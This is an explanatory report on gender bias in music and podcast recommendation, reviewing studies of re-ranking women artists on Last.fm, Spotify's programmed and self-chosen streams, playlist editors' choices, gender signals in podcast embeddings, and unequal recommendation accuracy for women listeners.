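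The researchers sampled 1,000 readers from each of their datasets and used several algorithms to generate 50 recommendations for each. On Goodreads, women had written an average of 44.8% of the books in a reader's history. When the algorithms used only which books people had added, not their ratings, women's share of the recommendations ranged from 42.2% to 49.1%, depending on the algorithm. As with ALS on Last.fm, the overall shares in histories and recommendations were close.

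Ekstrand and Kluver also measured how far each reader's own leaning carried over, which Ferraro and colleagues did not. They expressed shares as log-odds, the logarithm of women's share divided by men's, and fitted a line:

log-odds in recommendations = b + s × log-odds in the reader's history

The recommender would copy every reader's balance exactly if s = 1 and b = 0, and would give everyone the same balance, whatever they had read, if s = 0. Most slopes were above 0.5 when the algorithms ignored ratings. A slope of exactly 0.5 with b = 0 would reduce the differences between readers without removing them. A reader whose history was 80% women would get recommendations that were 67% women, and one whose history was 20% women would get 33%.

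Using the ratings made the slopes small, and a reader whose history was split evenly between men and women got more books by men than by women. The same readers and books can therefore produce a different gender balance when the company changes what it counts as a sign of interest.

### Moving men down the list

The remedy in *Break the Loop* is a form of re-ranking, which means reordering a finished recommendation list to meet an additional goal. The system moves every man down by a fixed number of places, λ, and leaves the women where they are. It then sorts the artists by their new places and shows the top ten.

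Suppose λ is 7 and a listener's ranking has women in 8th, 10th and 12th place and men in the other places down to 14th. Each man drops seven places, so the man in 1st drops to 8th, level with the first woman, and the man in 2nd drops to 9th. If women are placed first in ties, the new list is as follows:

| New place | Artist | Old place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 8 |
| 2 | Man | 1 |
| 3 | Man | 2 |
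| 4 | Woman | 10 |
| 5 | Man | 3 |
| 6 | Man | 4 |
| 7 | Woman | 12 |
| 8 | Man | 5 |
| 9 | Man | 6 |
| 10 | Man | 7 |

The listener now sees three women instead of two, and a woman comes first. The man who was 9th has dropped out. Nobody falls seven places, because a man moves down only when a woman overtakes him, and an all-male ranking would not change. A λ of 20 puts every woman in the top 20 ahead of every man.

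Ferraro and colleagues simulated the feedback loop to see the effect over time. In each round, every simulated listener played all ten recommended artists, and the researchers added those plays to the data and retrained ALS on it. They ran 20 rounds for each value of λ. Because listeners played the whole list, its order didn't affect the next round, so re-ranking could change the data only by moving women into the top ten from further down.

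With λ = 7, women's share of recommendations ended at about 27%, almost 2 percentage points above their share of past listening. With λ = 20, the difference was over 6 points. The researchers preferred 7 because it also brought the first woman and the first man to similar positions in the long run. This makes sense, since the first woman and the first man were originally about six places apart. But 27% is still far below the even split that several of the musicians had asked for.

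These gains look small for shifts of this size. Even if lists were as lopsided as in the earlier example, λ = 7 should raise women's share of the ten places by about nine percentage points in the first round. The reported shares may therefore come from the lists ALS produced in each round before re-ranking, or from a list longer than ten. The first explanation is consistent with the researchers' statement in The Conversation that the retrained algorithm placed women higher "even before our re-ranking". If the shares were measured before re-ranking, listeners would see more women than the study's percentages suggest.

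Raising women's share made the ranking less accurate. The researchers had hidden a fifth of each listener's artists during training, and they scored the lists by how high these artists appeared. The score, nDCG, gives a hidden artist in place n a credit of 1 ÷ log₂(n + 1), so first place earns 1 and third place 0.5, then divides the total by the highest total possible. On average, λ = 5 reduced this score by 2.2%, λ = 7 by 4.9%, λ = 10 by 6.7% and λ = 20 by 15.0%. At both λ = 7 and λ = 20, the score fell by roughly 2.5% for each percentage point added to women's share.

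Ekstrand and Kluver tried stricter rules on books. One skipped any book that would worsen the list's gender balance, so that the list had roughly equal numbers of books by women and men. When the algorithms ignored ratings, the better version of this rule reduced accuracy by between 1.7% and 8.0%. A cruder version, which never returned to a skipped book, reduced it by between 4.4% and 15.4%. Matching each reader's own past gender balance reduced it even less, by at most 4.2%.

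Recommending equal numbers of women and men was easier for books than it would be for music, because readers' histories were already more balanced. Missing labels also made it easier, since about 65% of the books in the Goodreads data had no usable author gender and the balancing rules did not restrict those books. A streaming service that balanced only its labelled artists would also leave unlabelled artists unrestricted.

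The accuracy score counts a recommendation as correct only if the listener had already played the artist, so recommending a woman whom the listener has never heard but would love counts as a mistake. A 4.9% loss of accuracy therefore does not mean that listeners would be 4.9% less satisfied. Meehan and Pauwels, in *Artist Considerations in Offline Evaluation of Music Recommender Systems*, found that how well recommenders predict songs differs significantly between artists the user already knows and artists who are new to the user. A method meant to introduce people to women artists they don't know may do better with real listeners than its score suggests, or worse if people skip what they don't recognise.

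### Whether the system matters more than the listener

The first simulation assumed that listeners play whatever they are given, and showed how the algorithm responds. The Conversation article says that, with re-ranking, users "would start changing their behaviour", but the simulation assumed that change rather than tested it.

After Bauer and Ferraro (2023), in *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, had explored several other remedies by simulation, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It’s Not You, It’s Me*, varied the listeners as well. They used newer Last.fm data with 78,021 listeners and 187,471 solo artists, 21.7% of them women. They started from two kinds of matrix factorisation and compared three ways of re-ranking:

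- moving the first woman in the list to the top and leaving everyone else in order;
- moving men down, with λ set to 5 or 7;
- a rule called FAIR, which steps in only when there are so few women so far that a target of 50% becomes statistically implausible.

They combined these with four models of how listeners choose from ten recommended artists. In the simplest, listeners played all ten. In the second, they played each artist with a probability of one half. In the third, they worked down the list, played each artist with a probability of one half, and had a 30% chance of giving up after each one. The fourth was the same except that listeners were 10% more likely to play men. The simulation ran for five rounds because effects in earlier work had settled by then.

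Re-ranking made a large difference to women's exposure, but the choice model had very little effect. Moving men down seven places came closest to equal exposure. Moving a single woman to the top did more than FAIR, which barely improved on no re-ranking. FAIR's small effect is understandable, since at a significance level of 5%, for example, it would allow four men in a row at the top and require only two women in ten places. A list that reflected this catalogue would already have about two.

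Without re-ranking, exposure reached a smaller fraction of women than of men. FAIR's one advantage was that it narrowed this difference. The rule that most increases women's total share of exposure may therefore not be the best one for women who aren't yet famous.

Ferraro and colleagues conclude that the recommender matters more than its users, but their comparison was uneven because their biased listeners were only slightly biased. Under the third choice model, a listener looks at about 3.2 artists in each round and plays 1.6, or about eight over the whole simulation. If a quarter of the artists they look at are women, the listener plays two women and about 6.1 men without the bias, and two women and about 6.7 men with the 10% bias. Women's share of the new plays falls from 25% to 23%. These few plays are added to a history that already covers at least 15 artists, so it would be surprising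 if the bias had changed the recommendations much.

The measures also favoured the system. Ferraro and colleagues measured women's positions in the lists after re-ranking, which the system repeated in every round. If it moved a woman to the top, the measures recorded her there whatever listeners had done in the previous round. A woman whom everyone skipped still counted as having had exposure. Counting plays would have given listeners' choices more chance to affect the results.

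The conclusion may still hold for stronger biases. If re-ranking raised women from a quarter to half of the artists people looked at, listeners would have to be three times as likely to play a man as a woman for women's share of plays to stay at a quarter. It is unknown whether many people are that selective when they hear an unfamiliar song. Ferraro and colleagues planned to simulate more heavily biased listeners, which would show how much bias it takes for re-ranking to start to fail, but not how biased real listeners are.

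### Evidence from real listeners

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published trial in which a service re-ranked real people's music recommendations by artist gender and tracked what they played. Ferraro and colleagues called for one in 2021. Spotify's streaming data can partly fill the gap, but they do not come from such a trial.

In the closest recent work, *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*, Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff (2025) built a prototype that let listeners adjust artist gender, nationality, popularity and the variety of genres. In 42 sessions with Dutch participants, the controls made the recommendations seem substantially fairer and made people feel substantially more in control. This suggests that listeners may welcome such controls when they operate them themselves. It doesn't show how they would react to a service that moved male artists down the recommendations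 without asking, which is what worried the musician who wanted gradual change.

Another experiment lasted long enough to show a change in attitudes, but it did not study gender. Porcaro (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, sent 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks. Most participants had not known or liked the genre much beforehand. Varied recommendations made them more open to it and weakened some of their stereotypes about it. If repeated exposure to women artists in a male-dominated genre has a similar effect, it could change what people choose for themselves, and the gains might outlast the re-ranking. But rarely playing women is different from disliking an unfamiliar genre, and it may not respond to exposure in the same way.

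Few listeners might use an optional control that recommends more women artists. In *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), Italian listeners mentioned artists' gender when discussing their recommendations but rarely connected it with fairness or discrimination, and few seemed aware that women were under-represented. People who have not noticed an imbalance have little reason to look for a control that corrects it. A useful trial would therefore randomly assign listeners to an optional control, automatic re-ranking or no change, and record what they skip and what they later search for on their own.

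## Women artists in Spotify's recommended and self-chosen streams

Tests run from outside Spotify can show what it recommends, but not how that compares with what its users choose for themselves. *Tracking Gendered Streams* found men highly overrepresented in Spotify's recommendations to automated accounts, but these accounts have no preferences of their own for comparison. People with access to the company's data have made the comparison, and their results for recommendations as a whole differed from those for Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist.

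### Programmed and organic streams

Epps-Darling and colleagues sorted 30 days of Spotify streams, starting in early April 2020, by origin. Programmed streams come from editorial or algorithmic playlists, while organic streams are those the listener chose by searching or by picking a playlist from a personal library. Only plays of at least 30 seconds counted. The gender label described only the main artist, so a song by a man with a guest verse by a woman counted as male. All three authors did the work at Spotify, according to their conference poster, *Gender representation in music streaming* (2020).

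Women and mixed groups had 23.55% of programmed (recommended) streams and 21.75% of organic (self-chosen) streams, a bias disparity of +8% with organic listening as the baseline. Recommendations as a whole therefore did not contain less music by women than people chose for themselves. But only about one stream in five went to a female artist in both cases.

Differences in genre could produce the gap even if no one at Spotify were trying to promote women. Around 40% of pop performers were women or groups with at least one female member, while 95% of rap streams went to male-only acts. In metal, women had about 0.7% of streams and mixed groups 7.0%. If programmed listening contained five percentage points more pop than organic listening, and five points less rap, women's share would be 0.05 × (40 − 5) = 1.75 points higher, almost the whole gap. The published genre figures combine the two kinds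 of stream, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

The 30-second rule also means that the study counted only songs people kept listening to, not everything Spotify recommended. If listeners skipped recommended songs by women more often than those by men, women's share of Spotify's recommendations must have been higher than 23.55%. Earlier recommendations can also influence organic listening. If someone hears a song on an editorial playlist, saves it and plays it from their library a week later, that later play counts as an organic stream.

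### The lower share in Discover Weekly

Glenn McDonald, a data scientist at Spotify, published a more detailed breakdown, *Spotify Listening Patterns by Gender*, on the website Every Noise at Once. The table below compares its figures with those from the 2020 study.

| Kind of listening | Share by women and mixed groups | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All programmed streams | 23.55% | Epps-Darling and colleagues |
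| Organic streams | 21.75% | Epps-Darling and colleagues |
| Editorial playlists | 23.2% | McDonald |
| Discover Weekly | 19.7% | McDonald |
| Music listeners chose themselves | 23.1% | McDonald |

Discover Weekly was 3.4 percentage points below self-chosen listening, a bias disparity of −15%. Editorial playlists were almost level with it.

McDonald's page has no date, and people have quoted different numbers from it because it updated daily. McDonald added it in June 2018, according to a note in *Music Demographics, Accountability and Short Blasts of Finnish Metal* (2018). In *Playlisting Favorites*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2018) recorded an overall share of 21.3% that August, compared with 23.1% in the version above. The Lumberjack (2025), a student newspaper, dates two other numbers from that version to 2023, so the Discover Weekly figure is probably about three years newer than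 the 2020 study's data.

McDonald and Epps-Darling and colleagues used similar but not identical definitions. McDonald counted as female any "music whose performers are not exclusively male", which includes mixed groups, and called this the most optimistic definition the data allowed. In 2018, McDonald's category for self-chosen music covered listening that people started by going to an artist or album page and pressing play. Epps-Darling and colleagues' organic category is wider because it includes playlists from the listener's library.

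McDonald had an explanation for Discover Weekly. The system learned from which songs appeared together in users' playlists, and men made more and longer playlists than women, so men's habits carried more weight. The page's averages suggest that men would have outweighed women in a system trained on plays too. Women streamed 31.9% of their music from female or mixed-gender artists, and men 19.2%. For these to average 23.1%, men must have produced about 69% of streams, even though 44.3% of listeners were women. (This ignores non-binary listeners and anyone with no recorded gender.)

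A larger male audience is unlikely to explain Discover Weekly's low figure. If men and women each streamed women artists there at their usual rates, men would have to account for 96% of the playlist's streams to bring the average down to 19.7%. A more plausible alternative to McDonald's explanation is that the playlist is meant to introduce people to music they don't know. Women make up a smaller share of Chartmetric's undiscovered artists than of its superstars, so a playlist that features lesser-known artists might include fewer women even if men and women made the same number of playlists. McDonald's figures don't separate the two explanations.

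A fall in one product can easily disappear in an average. Suppose a fifth of programmed streams come from a playlist like Discover Weekly, at 19.7%, and the rest come from playlists at 24.5%:

0.2 × 19.7% + 0.8 × 24.5% = 23.5%

The average is then above the organic share of 21.75%, even though people who use the first playlist hear fewer women there than they would choose themselves. Epps-Darling and colleagues pooled editorial and algorithmic playlists for this comparison, noting that the line between them is blurred. In 2018 the two kinds had opposite effects on women's share of listening. McDonald wrote then that editorial playlists had a significantly higher share of women in almost every country, and that Spotify's editors had done this deliberately. By the later version, the editorial playlists' lead over self-chosen listening had shrunk to 0.1 points.

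### A conflict over men's and women's listening

The 12.7-point difference between women's and men's listening on McDonald's page contradicts the 2020 study by Epps-Darling and colleagues. They analysed September 2018 streams from a sample of 200,000 American subscribers and found no significant difference by gender in the share of female artists played (χ² = 0.04, p = 0.98), so they concluded that this share was independent of the listener's gender. The sources cover different years and countries, but it would be strange if so large a difference were completely absent among Americans.

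The test itself probably explains the conflict. A chi-squared test compares observed counts with the counts that would be expected if the groups had the same tastes, and its result grows with the number of observations. For two groups with n streams each, an average share p and a difference d between their shares,

χ² = n × d² ÷ (2 × p × (1 − p))

In McDonald's figures, the shares 0.319 and 0.192 differ by 0.127 (d) and average 0.2555 (p). With 100,000 streams in each group, χ² would be about 4,200, which is highly statistically significant. With one stream in each group (n = 1), χ² is 0.04, the value in the paper. A researcher would therefore get the published result by entering the shares where the test needs counts, as if the whole sample were one stream by a woman and one by a man.

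This is an inference, because the paper does not show what data went into the test, but two other results support it. The same test across seven age groups gave a χ² of 0.01. Even if age had no effect on taste, random variation between seven large groups would produce a value that small less than once in ten million samples. The comparison of programmed with organic streams gave a χ² of 80 million for a difference of only 1.8 points, and real stream counts produce values of that size.

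The test is therefore poor evidence that women and men play women artists equally. McDonald's figures are more believable. Music Tomorrow, a music analytics company, reports that data from the streaming service Deezer also show women listening to more female artists than men do.

### Whether recommendations changed what people chose

Epps-Darling and colleagues also found that, among the 200,000 subscribers, people who heard more women in recommendations tended to choose more women themselves. They used a regression that predicted women's share of each person's organic streams from women's shares of their algorithmic and editorial streams, along with the person's age, gender and favourite genre. The model accounted for about 37% of the variation between listeners, and its predictions were typically off by 15 percentage points.

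The link between women artists' share of algorithmic playlist streams and their share of organic streams was stronger for male listeners. When two men's algorithmic streams differed by 10 points in the share of women artists, the model predicted that their organic streams would differ by 0.76 points more than those of two women with the same 10-point difference. The link was weaker among listeners over 45. The paper describes these listeners as less likely to play women artists organically if they streamed more of them in algorithmic playlists, but the coefficients it reports for them only compare the strength of the link between age groups, so the link could still be positive for older listeners.

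None of this shows that recommendations changed anyone's listening. Frequent searches for Dua Lipa and Adele can lead the system to recommend more women, so the same correlation would appear even if recommendations had no effect on what people chose. The paper's abstract refers to users' "future organic listening", but the researchers measured both kinds of stream over the same 28 days, and they state that their results are not causal. Later papers have nonetheless cited the study as if it showed that raising women's share of recommendations led people to choose more women, an effect that the Last.fm simulations had to assume.

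### Bias in playlist editors' choices

Songs by women might make up a small share of an editorial playlist because editors pass over them, or because there are fewer to pick from. Aguiar and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 2017 Spotify data from 26 countries.

They first tested whether editors treated similar songs differently. They checked which of 6,650 songs involving leading artists reached seven large Spotify playlists, then estimated how a woman's involvement changed a song's chances, after allowing for the artist's streams in 2016, genre, tempo, key and other features. They repeated this for four definitions of a song by a woman. The strictest required every listed artist to be female, and the loosest required only one of the first two.

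Of the 28 estimates, 18 showed no statistically significant difference, seven were unfavourable to women and three were favourable. All seven unfavourable estimates came from RapCaviar and Rock This. Two of the three favourable ones came from Today's Top Hits, which had the most followers.

The differences are sizeable relative to the small share of songs that get onto these lists. On the strictest definition, songs by women were 1.2 percentage points less likely to make RapCaviar, which included 2.5% of all songs in the sample. On the loosest, they were 1.4 points more likely to make Today's Top Hits, which included 2.1% of the sample. The result for Rock This deserves little weight because it depends on 25 songs, one of them by a woman.

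This test uses past streams to measure how promising an artist's next song is, but past streams also reflect past promotion. Aguiar and colleagues cite an estimate that a place on Today's Top Hits adds about 20 million streams to a song. A woman whom editors overlooked in 2016 would therefore look less promising in the 2017 comparison than she was, and the test would count the result of the earlier bias as a legitimate reason to leave her out again. The controls may also omit things editors know, such as a label's plans for a song. In a later version of *Playlisting Favorites*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) call this kind of test "inherently unpromising" and rely on a second one.

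The second test uses New Music Friday, a weekly list on which editors rank new releases. If editors are biased against women, a woman's song would typically have to be better than a man's to reach the same rank, so it should then do better with listeners.

In the 2018 version, songs by women in the top 20 were 3.7 percentage points less likely than men's songs at the same rank to reach a country's daily top 200, using the strictest definition of a song by a woman. The loosest definition, which counted any song involving a woman, showed no clear difference across the top 20, but within the top ten these songs were 2.9 points more likely to reach the chart. The 2021 version estimates that editors placed women's songs about 1.4 ranks higher than their later streams warranted, though the difference in streams appeared only outside the top ten.

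This method assumes that a song's later streams show what rank it deserved. If listeners are quicker to skip an unfamiliar woman than an unfamiliar man, a woman's song will get fewer streams than an equally good song by a man, and an editor who ranked the two fairly will appear to favour women. Aguiar and colleagues found that differences in promotion did not seem to explain their results, but prejudice among listeners is harder to rule out. The University of Minnesota, where one of the researchers works, cautions that the 2021 findings apply only to New Music Friday.

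Any bias on the playlists explained little of women's low share of streams. The 2018 paper estimates that removing it would raise women's share of streams in the sample from 12.4% to 14.7% on the strictest definition, by about as much on the next strictest, and hardly at all on the two looser ones. Aguiar and colleagues instead point to supply. Women made about 21.5% of the new songs on Spotify in 2016 and 2017 whose artists had recognisable first names. Matching by first name covered only 30% of songs and worked only for solo artists.

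### Women's share at different levels of fame

Women's share of the artists on Spotify varies with popularity, so it is hard to sum up in one number. Epps-Darling and colleagues had professional curators label 1,330 artists by hand. The artists were drawn from six levels of popularity in February 2020, each with ten times the streams of the level below. Women were better represented among beginners than in the middle levels, and their share rose again among superstars, where there were fewer mixed-gender groups.

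If this dip is real, some of the shortage of successful women arises after they release music, when a playlist place could matter most. The evidence is fairly weak, though. The differences between levels were statistically significant (p = 0.025), but that test combined women, non-binary artists and mixed groups, so it does not confirm the rise in solo women at the top. The curators also could not find information on at least 300 more artists. If most of those were little-known, as seems likely, the figure for beginners is the least certain.

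### Later figures from France and Deezer

In *La place des femmes dans la filière musicale* (2025), the Centre national de la musique (CNM), the French public body for music, examined the 10,000 most-streamed songs in France in 2023. Female lead voices accounted for 20% of listening in playlists provided by the platforms and 17% in playlists made by users, compared with 18% of the songs overall.

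This agrees with the small advantage for programmed streams in the 2020 study, but CNM also combines editorial and algorithmic playlists, so a product like Discover Weekly could again be well below the average. The user playlists include some made by professionals, so they do not purely reflect listeners' tastes either.

CNM used software to classify the sound of the lead voice, so it did not have to decide a band's gender from its members. A mostly male band with a female singer would therefore count as female. The Dutch metal singer's objection to guessing gender by ear also applies to this method.

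CNM's *La diversité musicale en streaming audio* (2025) reports that female voices accounted for 19% of the top 10,000 songs in 2024 and 18% of their streams. Platform playlists had become the largest source of listening to these songs, with 36% of streams on the three services that CNM could break down, but the report does not divide that figure by gender. Rap accounted for 42% of all streams of the top 10,000 songs, and only about 1% of rap streams were for female voices, so women's share of streams in other genres was about 30%. A recommender in France could therefore lower women's share substantially just by suggesting more rap, even if it treated women's and men's songs the same within each genre.

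Deezer's latest figures are higher but don't distinguish recommended from self-chosen listening. Deezer (2025) reported that female artists had 26% of listening time in September 2025. According to RouteNote, a music distributor, women performed 30 of the service's 100 most-streamed tracks. Deezer reported an average of 27% of listening time for February 2026. Two months are too few to establish a trend, and shares of listening time are not directly comparable with Spotify's shares of streams.

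## How music and podcast recommenders treat women and men as listeners

Recommenders can also treat women and men differently as listeners, by giving them different content or by serving one group less well. Studying this requires data on listeners' gender, which companies hold but rarely write about. One exception is *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (Beattie, Corpus and colleagues, 2023), in which four Spotify employees studied the company's podcast recommender. They looked for what they call attribute association bias, meaning that a trait such as gender has become entangled in a model's vectors. For example, a podcast's vector can lie closer to women's vectors than to men's.

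### Finding a gender direction

The researchers examined a neural network that imitates matrix factorisation. It uses user and podcast vectors to pick candidates, which another part of the system then ranks. They sampled 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States, along with 31,181 English-language podcasts. They focused on true crime and sports because earlier research and Spotify's data showed that true crime listeners were mostly women and sports listeners were mostly men.

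Their simplest method starts with a subtraction:

gender direction = average of women's vectors − average of men's vectors

Suppose two women, Ana and Chloe, have the vectors (1, 4) and (2, 3), and two men, Ben and Dev, have (3, 2) and (4, 1). The women's average is (1.5, 3.5) and the men's is (3.5, 1.5), so the gender direction, from the men's average to the women's, is (−2, 2). Moving a vector in that direction lowers its first number and raises its second.

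The next step is to measure how far a podcast's vector points in that direction, using the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(a, b) = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a vector (x, y) is √(x² + y²). The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A positive score here therefore means a lean towards women.

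| Hypothetical podcast | Vector | Cosine with (−2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True crime | (1, 3) | 4 ÷ 8.94 = 0.45 |
| Comedy | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Sports | (4, 1) | −6 ÷ 11.66 = −0.51 |

A genre's score, which Beattie and colleagues call R-RIPA, is the average of these cosines over all its podcasts. A second measure, entity attribute association (EAA), skips the direction and compares each podcast with the listeners themselves:

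EAA = average cosine with women's vectors − average cosine with men's vectors

For the true crime podcast in the example, this is 0.98 − 0.66 = 0.32.

The third tool is a classifier, a program trained to predict gender from a vector. The researchers used a linear one, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the results and predicts "woman" if the total is above a cut-off. With weights of −1 and 1 and a cut-off of 0, it would classify all four listeners correctly, but it would label a woman with the vector (3, 2) a man. The more accurate the classifier is on people it was not trained on, the more the vectors reveal about gender. Its weights also form a direction, which can replace the first direction in the genre scores.

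### Training without the gender field

Spotify's model had used listeners' gender as an input. Beattie and colleagues trained it once with gender and once without, and compared the resulting vectors. The table uses the direction between the average vectors for women and men.

| Measure | Trained with gender | Trained without gender |
|---|---|---|
| True crime, average score | 0.138 | 0.129 |
| Sports, average score | −0.234 | −0.209 |
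| Distance between the genres, in standard deviations | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Both genres leaned in the expected direction, and deleting the field barely changed the distance between them. EAA fell more, by 19% for true crime and 22% for sports, because it also depends on the distance between women's and men's vectors, which had shrunk. With the classifier's direction, true crime's lean towards women grew from 0.132 to 0.182. The size of the effect therefore depends on the measure, as does whether true crime's lean shrinks or grows.

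The average sports podcast leaned about 1.7 times as strongly towards one gender as the average true crime podcast. Beattie and colleagues conclude that sports is much more strongly gendered because its total EAA is almost six times as large, but a total grows with the number of podcasts in the genre. Comparing the totals with the averages implies that the sample had about 3.4 times as many sports podcasts as true crime podcasts, and the classifier's error rates imply the same ratio.

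When the model used the gender field, the classifier predicted users' gender from their vectors with 99.3% accuracy, so the model had in effect stored the field. Removing the field lowered accuracy to about 83%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers then predicted gender from the podcasts alone, by averaging the vectors of three podcasts from the top of each person's listening history. These predictions were also about 83% accurate, whether or not the model had used the gender field.

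Even two listening choices can strongly suggest a listener's gender. Suppose 30% of women and 10% of men follow a true crime podcast, while 10% of women and 40% of men follow a sports podcast, and the two choices are independent within each gender. Then 27% of women (0.3 × 0.9) follow true crime but not sports, compared with 6% of men (0.1 × 0.6). If there are as many women as men, the probability that a listener who follows true crime but not sports is a woman is 27 ÷ 33, or 82%.

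Collaborative filtering picks up differences between women's and men's listening without gender labels, so deleting the gender that listeners reported does not remove the information about gender in their listening histories.

The researchers also ran the classifier on podcasts' vectors and compared its labels with the real audiences. With the gender field, it labelled "female" 71% of podcasts with a slight female majority and more than 95% of those with audiences over 70% female. Without the field, it labelled "female" 87% of podcasts with a slight female majority, which the researchers describe as greater accuracy. But the share of podcasts with a slight male majority that it labelled "male" fell from 52% to 30%. The researchers suggest that the model may distinguish "male" from "not male". A simpler explanation is that the cut-off, which was set on people's vectors, suited podcasts less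 well in the model without the gender field, so more podcasts of every kind were labelled "female".

The study establishes that the vectors contain gender associations, at least for two genres chosen because their audiences were already skewed. It does not show that Spotify exaggerated the skew. That would require comparing the recommended lists with what people would have chosen anyway, and the analysis stopped at the stage before ranking. The study also does not report whether deleting the field made the recommendations less accurate.

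### Less accurate music recommendations for women

Women and men can get different recommendations without either group getting worse ones. In *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) tested whether algorithms recommend music equally well to both, using the Last.fm histories of 4,415 women and 15,557 men. They trained six algorithms on 60% of the listeners. For other listeners, they gave each algorithm 80% of a person's songs and measured how high it ranked the hidden 20%, using the same nDCG score as the re-ranking experiments on women artists. The results below are for the top ten recommendations.

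They then tried a remedy called resampling. They duplicated randomly chosen women's histories in the training data until there were as many women as men, then retrained the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Men | Women | Women relative to men | Men, resampled | Women, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular songs for everyone | 0.045 | 0.049 | +9% | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| BPR | 0.129 | 0.117 | −9% | 0.124 | 0.116 |
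| MultiVAE | 0.197 | 0.173 | −12% | 0.188 | 0.166 |
| ALS | 0.251 | 0.205 | −18% | 0.248 | 0.204 |
| ItemKNN | 0.313 | 0.259 | −17% | 0.304 | 0.250 |
| SLIM | 0.378 | 0.315 | −17% | 0.372 | 0.312 |

All five personalised algorithms gave women significantly worse recommendations than they gave men. Two of them, BPR and ALS, are kinds of matrix factorisation, and a third, MultiVAE, is a neural network. The other two, ItemKNN and SLIM, recommend songs that people often play if they also play the songs in a listener's history.

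Melchiorre and colleagues warn that the more accurate algorithms were also less fair, because the absolute gap between men's and women's scores was widest for SLIM. In relative terms, though, women's disadvantage was about the same for the three best algorithms, and an algorithm that scores close to zero for everyone cannot have a large absolute gap. SLIM also gave women slightly better recommendations than any other algorithm gave men. Switching from SLIM to BPR would shrink the gap from 0.063 to 0.012 but make recommendations much worse for both groups.

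Resampling slightly narrowed most of the gaps, and BPR's was no longer statistically significant. But women's scores fell under all five personalised algorithms, and the gaps narrowed only because men's scores fell further.

Another of the study's measures exaggerates the inequality. SLIM recommended 10.0% of all songs to at least one man and 4.5% to at least one woman. But there were 3.5 times as many men as women, and a larger group will usually receive more different songs in total even if each person is served equally well. Individual women's lists had as varied a mix of artists as men's.

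### More popular songs than women usually play

Some of the same researchers used the same listeners to study popularity bias. In *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) compared each person's listening history with a recommendation list of the same length. They tested seven algorithms, including two baselines, one recommending random songs and the other the most popular ones. One of their measures, popularity lift, is the percentage rise in average song popularity from a person's history to their recommendations. Another uses medians instead of averages, so that a few huge hits don't dominate. The table gives the change in median popularity for a typical listener of each gender.

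| Algorithm | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| VAE (the same kind of network as MultiVAE) | +793% | +716% |
| ALS | +344% | +310% |
| SLIM | +87% | +104% |
| ItemKNN | +10% | +3% |
| BPR | +4% | −6% |

Four of the five personalised algorithms shifted women's recommendations towards popular songs more than men's, while the fifth, SLIM, shifted men's more. The choice of algorithm mattered far more than gender. With ALS, the middle song in a typical woman's list was about 4.4 times as popular as the middle song in her history, compared with 4.1 times for a man. With ItemKNN, both ratios were close to 1. ItemKNN was also the second most accurate of the seven algorithms, so a service could avoid most of this bias without using an inaccurate one.

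The design of the test may explain part of the difference between women and men. On average, the women had played 101 of the songs in the data and the men had played 153. Because Lesota and colleagues matched the length of each recommendation list to the person's history, women's lists were usually shorter. If an algorithm puts popular songs first, a shorter list contains a higher proportion of them.

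The two baselines suggest that this effect is real. Random songs fell further below women's usual level of popularity than below men's, which implies that women were already playing more popular songs. The increase from recommending the most popular songs should therefore have been smaller for women, but it was larger, at 1,257% compared with 859% for men. Everyone's recommendations came from the same popularity ranking, so the most likely reason is that women's lists stopped nearer the top. Giving everyone a list of the same length, such as 50 songs, would show how much of the gap remains.

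### Fewer women, smaller histories or different tastes

Women made up 22% of the listeners in these experiments, and men supplied 83% of the plays, so the algorithms learned mostly from men. Resampling included each woman's history about three and a half times, on average, which should have helped women if men's greater weight in training were the main problem. The experiment therefore counts against weight as the main cause. But repeating the same histories adds no information about what other women like, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger and more varied group of women would improve the recommendations.

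Women's shorter listening histories could lower their scores in two ways. First, the algorithm had about 81 songs from which to infer the average woman's taste, compared with 122 for the average man. Second, it had about 20 hidden songs to find for her and 31 for him. Ten correct recommendations earn a perfect score for either listener, and they are easier to get when more songs are hidden. Random guesses would hit the man's hidden songs about one and a half times as often. Part of the measured gap could therefore come from the scoring, although this affects people with very short histories less because the score adjusts when fewer than ten songs are hidden.

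Newer figures fit this explanation. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), which studies deliberate attempts to widen such gaps, includes results for a neural recommender on Last.fm data before any attack. Its nDCG, in percent, was 24.64 for men and 24.44 for women, a difference of less than 1%. Precision, the share of recommended items that were correct, was 10.85% for men and 9.06% for women, a difference of 17%. Precision is not adjusted for how many hidden items each listener has to find, so this is what one would expect if the algorithm ranked about equally well for both but women had smaller histories. The nearly equal nDCG also shows that the gaps of 2021 are not inevitable, but the data and the test differed, so it is hard to say what removed them.

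The third possibility is that women have less mainstream tastes. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports substantially less accurate recommendations for Last.fm users who listen outside the mainstream, including fans of folk, hard rock, ambient and electronic music. But the women in the 2021 data seem to have played slightly more popular songs than the men, and they got better recommendations than men when everyone was recommended the most popular songs. A taste for obscure music therefore cannot explain why their recommendations were worse overall. Their tastes may still have differed more from those of other listeners, since a song can be popular in general but have few fans among the people whose listening an algorithm learned from.

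A fairer comparison would match women and men who have equally long listening histories and play equally popular songs. If the gap remained, removing men from the training data until the groups were equal in size would show whether group size matters, without relying on copies. It would also help to test data from outside Last.fm, because gender gaps might vary with the dataset. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) repeated an earlier experiment on how algorithms treat music from listeners' own countries, and found that the biases measured on this family of Last.fm data varied significantly when the same algorithms were trained on data from Deezer.

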